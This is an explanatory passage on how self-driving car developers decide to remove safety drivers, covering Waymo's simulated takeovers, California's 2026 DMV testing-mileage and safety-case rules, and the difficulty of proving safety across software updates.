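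Removing the driver reduces crashes only if the driver's interventions cause more crashes than they prevent. Developers remove drivers before reaching that point. According to Waymo's own simulations, its drivers prevented 27 contacts in 2019, yet by early 2020 between 5% and 10% of the rides in its Phoenix service had nobody at the wheel. Waymo was applying a different standard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) refers to avoiding unreasonable risk, and describes checking after approval whether the cars still met the targets on which the decision was based.

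This standard is defensible, since a company can't keep a safety driver in every car for as long as one might prevent another collision. But it lets the company decide how much risk is reasonable. Many developers compare their cars with human drivers, but Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a lower overall crash rate is only the starting point.

Under California's 2026 rules, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with safety drivers and then 50,000 miles without them before it can apply to run a commercial service. For heavy vehicles, each stage takes 500,000 miles, according to the California DMV. The mileage for cars is too low to prove much. A system that would crash once every 50,000 miles without a safety driver, ten times as often as the average American driver, has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a dangerous error.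 To show with 95% confidence that its system would crash no more than once every 500,000 miles, a company would need about 1.5 million miles without a dangerous error.

The safety case that a company describes to the DMV before driverless testing has to cover five subjects:

- functional safety, which concerns faults in the equipment
- the safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken
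- the safety of the artificial intelligence
- cybersecurity
- the safety of its operations

The second subject should cover errors like the one in Tempe. But the company describes its evidence and need not submit all of it, so a lot depends on how hard the DMV questions the description. The department may bring in outside experts to help. *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), the draft rules it published in January 2026, lists 14 elements of a safety case. None specifically covers how many errors the safety drivers caught or missed, although that affects how useful the supervised miles are as evidence.

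The most direct evidence about how a system drives alone comes from miles driven without a safety driver, so a developer can collect it only after removing the driver. Tesla's robotaxi report of October 2026 and Waymo's much longer record are both based on such miles. A cautious developer can limit the danger by starting with a few cars on familiar roads at low speed, and the DMV can now impose its own limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions.

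Software updates complicate the decision further. Waymo replayed its 2019 takeovers with the software that was running at the time, because newer versions had already learned from those events, which would have inflated their results. Evidence about one version also doesn't prove that the next is as safe. The DMV proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work could be burdensome. A company now has to describe its safety case when it applies for a permit or when the DMV asks, so it can withdraw its drivers based on evidence about one version of the software and later run another.
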